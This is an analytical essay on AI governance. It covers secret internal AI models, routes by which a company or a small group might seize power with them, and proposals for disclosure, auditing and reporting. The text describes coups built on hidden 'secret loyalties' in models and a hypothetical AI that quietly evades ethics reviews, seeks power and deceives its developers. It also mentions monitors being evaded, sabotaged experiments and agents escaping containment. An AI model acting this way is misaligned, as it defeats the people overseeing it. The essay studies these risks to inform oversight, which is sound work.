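The most obvious use of a secret model is to make money. Stix and colleagues point out that a company can copy AI workers and run them day and night. They think a few such companies could outcompete businesses staffed by people in almost any industry. Customers wouldn't have to know that AI had made the products, as in Tegmark's story of the Omega Team. But a large business leaves traces in contracts, tax returns and lawsuits. If a company came to dominate five unrelated industries in a year, people would notice even if its model stayed secret, and competition authorities would want an explanation.

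Secrecy also costs money. In the fuller version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make the AI more capable still. A company that sells only its second-best model weakens this loop. It can make up the difference with outside investment, which funds most of AI developers' spending, but investors on that scale expect to be told what they are funding.

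Of the kinds of power in the second premise, cyber power is the easiest to gain without releasing a model, because hacking needs no customers. The victim of the Hugging Face break-in noticed it quickly, but that break-in happened by accident during a test. Someone who deliberately used an internal model to hack would choose targets more carefully and try to hide the intrusion.

AI models may become good at hacking before they become good at political persuasion. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research itself, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. They expect the fastest progress in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Hacking also fits this description, because a break-in clearly succeeds or fails. A plan to win over a parliament is harder to check and can't be tried thousands of times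 in advance. An internal model could therefore be years ahead in AI research and hacking while its political advice was no better than a good consultant's. The gap might close later, for instance if the model discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

Political influence can be partly secret. Stix and colleagues imagine a model that writes persuasive material, identifies people's psychological weaknesses and plans elaborate schemes for its users. The material has to reach its audience, so outsiders can see it, but they may not be able to tell who wrote it or that thousands of apparently separate messages belong to one campaign.

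Taking over a state by force is the hardest to do in private. Stix and colleagues list several methods: using AI systems that obey illegal orders, hacking automated military systems, developing new weapons in secret, turning an industrial lead into a military one, and paralysing a country's defences before anyone can organise resistance. Some of these depend on other people's decisions. Hacking an army's AI systems could give someone control of the army only if it already relied on those systems, and governments decide whether it does, sometimes after a public debate.

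They credit this list to *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Two of its ideas are especially relevant to secrecy. Exclusive access means that only a few people have AI capabilities useful for a coup, so the people who would normally resist have no comparable tools. A secret loyalty is a model's hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone.

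Exclusive access lasts only as long as the strongest model stays inside the company. Plotters who give a model a secret loyalty want it released, because the loyalty is of little use until an army, a ministry or millions of customers depend on the model. The company then releases the model and conceals only the loyalty. Outsiders can test a released model, but if the loyalty affects its behavior only in rare situations, they would have to guess which ones. Laws that focus on release would at least bring such a model to a regulator's attention, though an ordinary safety test might well miss the loyalty.

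A small group with exclusive access to a strong internal model could also use it to build the same loyalty into the weaker models that everybody else uses. If most of the code and training data already came from AI, few people would be likely to notice the change.

### Who directs the models

People who planned coups in the past needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plot. Corporate abuses also tend to require staff to carry out instructions, and they leave a paper trail. Stix and colleagues argue that highly capable AI could replace most of these people.

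Access to the strongest internal models of 2026 extended beyond a few leaders. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely and Model 2 heavily. But access to a model doesn't let an employee decide what most of its copies do. An engineer might run ten copies at once, while whoever allocates the company's chips could run a million. If the chief executive gave half the chips to a project that only three people could see, those three would direct half of the company's AI labour, even if every employee had an account. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, but developers don't publish how they divide computing power among internal projects, so it is hard for outsiders to check.

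A model could also refuse to take part, as a conscientious official might. That would restore some of the protection that human helpers used to provide, but only if the people at the top couldn't switch to a helpful-only version.

The few people in charge might also not really be in control. Someone who plots against the rest of the company can't ask a large team to check the AI's work, so he has to trust the AI more than other users do. If the model has goals of its own, he may be serving those goals instead of his own.

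Stix and colleagues give an example in which nobody plots. A company tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more resources and more freedom. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its objective. Whenever it quietly gets round one of these obstacles, it does better at its task, and training reinforces the habit. Eventually it routinely seeks power and deceives its developers to avoid being stopped. Until the end, the company's leaders might see only a very successful research programme.

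A takeover by a misaligned AI model is a different danger from a takeover by people, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Both are more likely to go unnoticed when few people can see what a model is doing. Someone trying to seize power with a model might remove the only people who could have warned him that it was misaligned.

### What outsiders could find out in time

In 2026, outsiders usually found out about a model within weeks or months, and they learned a little about how fast it was speeding up research, mostly from figures that the companies chose to publish. They learned almost nothing about what company leaders privately asked their models to do, which they would need to know to stop a deliberate seizure of power.

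Whether a disclosure delay is too long depends on how much AI progress has sped up. If progress were ten times faster, a delay like the ten weeks before OpenAI disclosed its long-running model's escape would hide nearly two years of progress at the original pace, and the model would probably be obsolete by the time of disclosure.

Public releases can reveal that a company's research has sped up. If a company releases a new model every six months and its research doubles in speed, each new model should improve on the last by a year of ordinary progress. To hide this, the company would have to hold back part of each improvement so that its products seemed to get better at the old rate. It could do that for a while, but it would earn less and risk losing customers to a rival that held back less. A secret acceleration of a few months is therefore much more plausible than one of several years.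 But if research sped up enough, a few months might be all a company needed to gain control.

Leaks are the other main source of information, and a secret known to thousands of staff probably won't last. But people have to believe what they hear. An employee who announces that AI has massively accelerated the company's research will sound much like the company's own marketing. Internal messages, logs or the model's actual results would be more convincing, but they are riskier to leak. If there were repeated false alarms, the public would learn to ignore warnings, including true ones.

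Stix and colleagues warn that an acceleration inside a company might give outsiders no visible warning. That claim seems too strong for a company that still has thousands of employees, customers and investors. It is more convincing for a project that only a few people at such a company know about, because the company's normal business would continue.

### A plot or a gradual drift

Stix and colleagues distinguish an intentional seizure of power from an unintentional one, in which nobody has to break a law or want to rule. This could happen if governments came to depend on a company's AI for critical work. The company's internal systems might begin to advise ministers and shape public debate, and elected institutions would gradually matter less.

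A plot to seize power depends on secrecy, because people who know about it can resist, but a company can also gain power gradually and largely in the open. Suppose a government buys a developer's AI software for drafting documents, then for cyber defence, then for intelligence analysis. The government knows what it bought, but may not know that the developer keeps a version a year ahead of the one it sold. When they negotiate over a new AI law, the developer could use the better version to predict what the government's AI will recommend. Officials may also hesitate to annoy a supplier they can't replace.

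The usual limits on companies may weaken in this case. Stix and colleagues expect that firms run largely by AI could make decisions faster than regulators could investigate them, and that strikes would lose much of their force once machines did most of the work. A law against conspiracy wouldn't help, because nobody in this case has conspired. Governments would do better to buy from several suppliers and keep some expertise of their own, neither of which requires access to companies' secrets.

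One version can turn into the other. An executive with unrestricted access might begin with harmless private uses and gradually start using the model against opponents. An investigator might find no moment when the plan began.

The few who gain power may also be politicians. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid technological change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. If a company briefs only a president and his closest advisers about its model, it has formally disclosed the model to the government, but it may also have enlarged the group that benefits from keeping everyone else uninformed.

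### Whether knowing would be enough

Institutions mostly act on what they know, but some of their rules protect people against dangers that nobody has detected. Elections take place on fixed dates whether or not anyone suspects a plot. If a weapons system needs approval from two officers, a hacker with one officer's password can't fire it. Such rules don't depend on a leak, though they may protect less well against an AI that can imitate both officers.

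Most other checks require information. Boards and congressional committees need to know there is something to ask about, and a court can act only when someone brings a case with evidence that a law was broken. Rival developers need the least information, because they can guess from their own models what a competitor is likely to have, but they may respond by working faster instead of warning others.

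People do often act on what they can see. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Neighbours can see a data centre without a whistleblower's help. The Trump administration had been inclined to leave AI companies alone, but became more willing to intervene once it knew about Mythos. These cases support the premise, since action followed knowledge. They give less reason to expect that the action will fit the problem. Cancelling a data centre slows an open developer as much as a secretive one, and doesn't change who controls the chips already in use.

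*AI 2027* gives the clearest reason to doubt that public knowledge is enough to stop a few people from gaining control. Even in its happier ending, a small committee still controls the world's most powerful AI after the leak. Voters know the committee exists, but they have no comparable AI they can trust to advise them.

The October leak comes too late to give many people much influence. Most of the people with the authority to act on it already knew what it revealed. Their committee changes what happens to Agent-4 in one of the endings, so the leak has some effect, but it moves power from one small group to a slightly larger one.

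If the same newspaper story had run in January, it would have reached Congress when research was going 3 times as fast as normal, rather than 50 times, and when OpenBrain still needed most of its staff. Congress would have had far more influence over the company then but less reason to use it, because there was no memo about a model working against its makers, only a capable model that the company had decided not to sell.

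## What developers could disclose and whether it would help

Congress would have learned little more from a January newspaper story about OpenBrain's unsold model than that the model existed. To decide whether to step in, Congress would have needed to know how much the model was speeding up research, who directed it and who checked its work. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have listed such facts for developers to disclose. Outsiders would learn a good deal from most of the items about what internal models can do, but much less about how a company's leaders use them.

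### What the proposals ask for

Charnock and colleagues give the most specific list of questions for developers, with 15 questions in four groups. For each group, they consider what could go wrong if a developer answered and how to reduce that risk.

| Group | Examples of what to disclose | Risk | Way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; how internal models differ from public ones | Rivals learn of a new model early, or speed up their own research | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; give rounded figures |
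| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering | Rivals learn how the company works; critics object to so much autonomy | Publish a general description; give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety measures | Monitoring; attempts to fool the monitors | Attackers, or the model itself, learn how to evade them | Publish how the company trains models to behave; keep details of the monitors confidential |
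| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company responds to warning signs | Embarrassment; less effort to find problems that the company would have to report | Let outside reviewers keep some findings confidential |

Companies may not want to answer all 15 questions, so Charnock and colleagues pick four that they think would place little burden on a developer. The four cover which worrying behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues do not include who has access, and they also give low priority to how many internal models are running and for how long, which anyone measuring a release lag would want to know.

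Stix and colleagues concentrate on what a company should do before staff start using a model. They want it to write a system card, set rules for who may use the model, and have a board oversee internal use. The company would also keep usage logs and share information with staff and selected officials. In the hypothetical case of a model that staff use from February to August, the company would write a card about the strong version before February, instead of one about the weak version in September.

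Kwon and Casper set out options for regulators without endorsing any. A law could apply to a model based on what it does, such as work the company relies on or tasks that give it access to sensitive systems. A company couldn't escape such a law by calling the work research, but officials would have to rely on the company's account of what the model does. A law could instead apply once the total computing power used to run a model passes a set threshold. This would be easier to check, but it might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Kwon and Casper also suggest that companies attach test data and methods to their quarterly summaries and keep records of every change to a system for officials to inspect.

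In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney worry that spies or criminals will steal, misuse or sabotage the models. Their proposals, as summarised by Charnock and colleagues, again include regular reports and outside evaluation.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to measure how far AI has taken over a company's research and whether people can still oversee it. The paper defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen this gap because it produces more code and experiments to check, while the company may employ fewer people to check them. The measures include how researchers spend their time, how often AI-made work has defects, how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour, and what share of research spending goes on computing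 power.

No single measure is enough. As AI improves, a company might need fewer researchers, or it might hire more while some steps still require a person, so a steady headcount doesn't show that people are in charge. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. They suspect safety research is harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if models hide their faults.

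### Who needs to know what

Most of the risks in Charnock and colleagues' list arise because competitors, attackers or critics could read the answers. A developer can reduce these risks by sharing the answers with fewer people, without keeping them entirely secret. Charnock and colleagues want a general public report and a confidential one with the details. Delaney and colleagues would send signs of insider threats to regulators but not publish them. This makes sense, because an employee who planned to misuse a model could also read a published list of warning signs.

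A developer can also disclose different parts of a result to different audiences. For one of Chan and colleagues' measures, a company tells a model to sabotage research secretly and counts how often its monitors detect the sabotage. The overall percentage would be fairly safe to publish. A breakdown by type of sabotage would show an attacker which methods work, so only a regulator or auditor should get it.

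The table sorts the main items by audience. Charnock and colleagues leave the exact split between audiences to developers for now, so some entries are suggestions that go beyond the published proposals.

| Information | Staff | Regulator or auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new internal model exists | At first use | At first use | After a short delay |
| Test scores | In full | In full, with methods | Main scores |
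| How the company uses the model | In full for safety staff | Its part in training new models; its autonomy | General kinds of task |
| Safeguards | In full for safety and security staff | In full, with results of attempts to defeat them | General description |
| Who has access | Names and changes, for safety staff and directors | Numbers, seniority and any unguarded versions | Approximate number |
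| Division of computing power | In full for directors | In full | Industry totals |
| Incidents | At once | Within days | Summary once the company has fixed the weakness |

Confidential reports may only add to the number of insiders if everyone who reads them answers to the same person. OpenBrain also told selected officials about its model, but all of them worked in the executive branch. A report would be harder to suppress if it also went to people with different bosses, such as a state office, a congressional committee and the company's own directors.

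### How old a report can be

A quarterly report is three months old by the time the next one arrives. The table shows how much ordinary algorithmic progress goes unreported during delays of different lengths, at progress multipliers of 2 and 10.

| Time since the last report | Ordinary progress hidden at 2x | At 10x |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2 years | 10 years |
| Three months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
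| One month | 2 months | 10 months |
| 15 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| 72 hours | 6 days | 1 month |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out the time needed to write the report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for what Charnock and colleagues call the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across several companies. METR's report covered February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May, so even its newest evidence was about seven weeks old by then.

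Quarterly reports seem tolerable while the multiplier is between 1 and 2. At 10, a company would have to report about every 18 days to keep hidden progress to six months' worth. A regulator could demand more frequent reports as research sped up, but it would learn of the speedup from the reports. In *AI 2027* the multiplier rises from 10 to 50 between June and September, so a regulator with a perfectly accurate June report would still be badly wrong about progress over the summer.

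A company could instead report whenever something important changes. It could report each new model, but companies train some models continuously and can call a new model an update. It could also report jumps in ability, which are closer to what regulators care about. To detect a jump, however, the company needs tests that its best models don't already pass, and it has a reason not to test too thoroughly. Kwon and Casper add that a company might train its models to do well on the tests that determine when it has to report.

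A change in who has access is easier to establish, because it leaves a dated record and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. Large companies change permissions every day, so the rule would have to single out the important changes, such as new access to a copy without safeguards or new permission to alter the next model's training. The rule would miss a model that became much stronger while the same people kept using it.

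Fixed dates have a great advantage over all of these triggers because the regulator knows when a quarterly report is missing. If a report is due only after a jump in ability, the regulator can't tell from the lack of a report whether the company failed to report a jump or had none.

Charnock and colleagues therefore combine the two, proposing a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Delaney and colleagues would make the length of a report depend on how much capability or risk had grown since the last one, so a company whose systems had hardly changed could mostly confirm what it said before. Combining triggers with a schedule is probably the best option available, although Charnock and colleagues concede that frequent triggers could lead developers to rush their reports. For now, the company would also usually decide which changes count as significant.

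### Which items would reveal private use by leaders

The case of the two executives with a private copy of an internal model, without safeguards or monitoring, is a good test of these proposals. Benchmark scores wouldn't reveal what they were doing, since a model gets the same scores whoever uses it. A list of tasks probably wouldn't either, because two people's conversations are a tiny part of the total, and the company could truthfully report that staff use the model for coding and research. Figures on computing power would help only if the executives gave a large share of the company's chips to a private project.

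A survey proposed by Chan and colleagues comes closer. People who make high-stakes research decisions, such as how to divide computing power between teams, would report what AI contributed. They might say that it supplied the analysis, or that they adopted its recommendation almost unchanged. Their answers could show a board that its chief executive was relying heavily on a model nobody else could question. But the survey covers research decisions rather than politics, and people with something to hide can lie.

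An access list would help if it were detailed enough. Charnock and colleagues ask for the approximate number of employees with access and their seniority. A company could truthfully answer "3,000 staff at all levels" without revealing the two executives. To expose them, the list would have to cover each version of the model separately and show who can remove its safeguards. An entry for an unmonitored copy with two users, both executives, would then be hard to overlook.

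Usage logs could show what the executives asked for. They would also contain legal advice, merger plans and personal matters, so a company has good reasons to limit who reads them. The company could let safety staff see who used which version and for how long, and let an independent director or auditor read the conversations when something looked odd. This wouldn't work if the executives could edit the logs or switch them off, and the people who maintain the logs usually work for the executives.

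More mundane disclosures can also help indirectly. If a company made a false claim about monitoring, the engineer who maintains the logs might then have a violation of the law to report. The more specific a company's claims are, the more likely someone inside will know if one is false.

### Who checks the answers

All these proposals depend on developers answering truthfully. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim turns out to be false. This argument works for facts that will probably become public anyway, such as how strong a model was, but less well for leaders' private use of models, which may never become public.

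Penalties could make lying riskier, but the government would still have to discover the lie. Kwon and Casper mention fines that grow with a company's revenue, a ban on releases until the company shows it follows the rules internally, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. Personal liability seems best suited to a secret kept by a few leaders, because they would face some of the punishment themselves.

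Outside auditors could check more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit of one model can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company, because developers run many versions and the most visible one may be the best behaved. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it allocates computing power and makes decisions. They describe four levels of assurance and give very uncertain estimates of the cost.

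| Level | Length | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and "shadow" systems; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, for instance with compromised monitoring |
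| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable immediately and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily.

The executives' private copy is a shadow system, so a level 2 audit would probably miss it. At level 3, auditors could examine any system and interview anyone relevant, so they would have a fair chance of finding it. Their accounts of computing power might not help, because these are meant to reveal undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, and two people can talk to an existing model without training anything. Only level 4 is meant to catch even small hidden uses by people who are actively trying to deceive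 the auditors. Until level 4 audits exist, a colleague is more likely than an auditor to find the copy. Auditors could still help by giving that colleague someone independent to tell, and at level 4 Brundage and colleagues propose paying whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power.

Less ambitious reviews help catch ordinary mistakes. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found weaknesses in them.

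In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The Federation of American Scientists' announcement *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes embedding as part of Amodei's call for "pacing the frontier". By early December OpenAI had agreed to admit some evaluators, according to Mowshowitz. An embedded evaluator could learn of a new model on its first day of use and hear staff talk about it, months before an annual audit began. The disclosure lag could fall to hours for the evaluator, but for the public it would depend on what the evaluator was allowed to publish.

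Voluntary arrangements let the company influence who evaluates it and what the evaluators may see and say. Brundage and colleagues note that today's evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money. They want rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. Under their proposal, auditors would choose their own tests, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get at least a summary or redacted version.

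The same conditions make sense for embedded evaluators, who may also come to think of the staff as colleagues. If the chief executive picks an evaluator, seats her with the safety team and must approve anything she publishes, the evaluator might be very good at spotting accidents but little use as a check on the chief executive.

### Costs, trade secrets and theft

Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. A $4 million annual audit would equal a little over an hour of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of the reports themselves, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models. A company that finds this difficult probably needs such a list anyway. Later reports could reuse test results and the summaries the company already sends to California.

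Delay is a more serious drawback. If staff can't use a model until its system card is finished, and the card takes three weeks to write, researchers lose three weeks with the model. A company could write a short card before first use, with the main test results and safeguards, and a full one later. This would fit Delaney and colleagues' idea that a bigger jump in risk calls for a longer report.

Disclosure may also discourage companies from looking for problems, since they can't report what they haven't found. Keeping disclosures confidential helps a little, because a company has less to fear from a private reviewer than from press coverage. Having an auditor choose the tests would help more, because the company could no longer avoid finding problems by not testing for them.

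On trade secrets, Kwon and Casper point out that banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already show regulators confidential information under rules that prevent publication. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, or that an AI system could summarise material too secret to share. Some information would still leak, but the reports needn't include the most valuable technical secrets. For example, a developer can tell a regulator that a model writes most of the training code without showing the code itself.

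Theft is a harder problem, because detailed reports from every leading developer would make one government office an attractive target for spies. The reports should leave out where the model weights are stored and how to access them. But secrecy has not necessarily kept the models safe. Acharya and Delaney argue that the industry's security is probably too weak to stop the most capable attackers, including governments. Kwon and Casper add that competition discourages expensive protections, such as keeping development computers off the internet. A company that keeps these weaknesses to itself is mainly under pressure from competitors to move quickly, but an outside expert who knew about them could press it to fix them.

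Regulators may lack the staff to interpret what they receive. Kwon and Casper accept that officials would need secure facilities and technical experts. Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the work to private auditors, supervised by a new non-profit body that could withdraw their accreditation. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants the government to do more itself. After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped containment, she called companies' voluntary reports insufficient. She asked for mandatory incident reports, and for the government to be able to investigate serious cases and see more of companies' internal deployments.

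Even a well-staffed regulator would need to know which figures should worry it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how far AI has taken over their research. Anthropic's include how well people can oversee and stop AI agents, and OpenAI's include how often agents need human help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither company has proposed a level at which these measures would trigger limits, and that Chan and colleagues don't offer a clear one either. Without such a level, a company could report every quarter that experts were reviewing less of its training code without breaking any rule. If it had promised to slow down once they reviewed less than half, the regulator would at least know when to ask why it hadn't slowed down.
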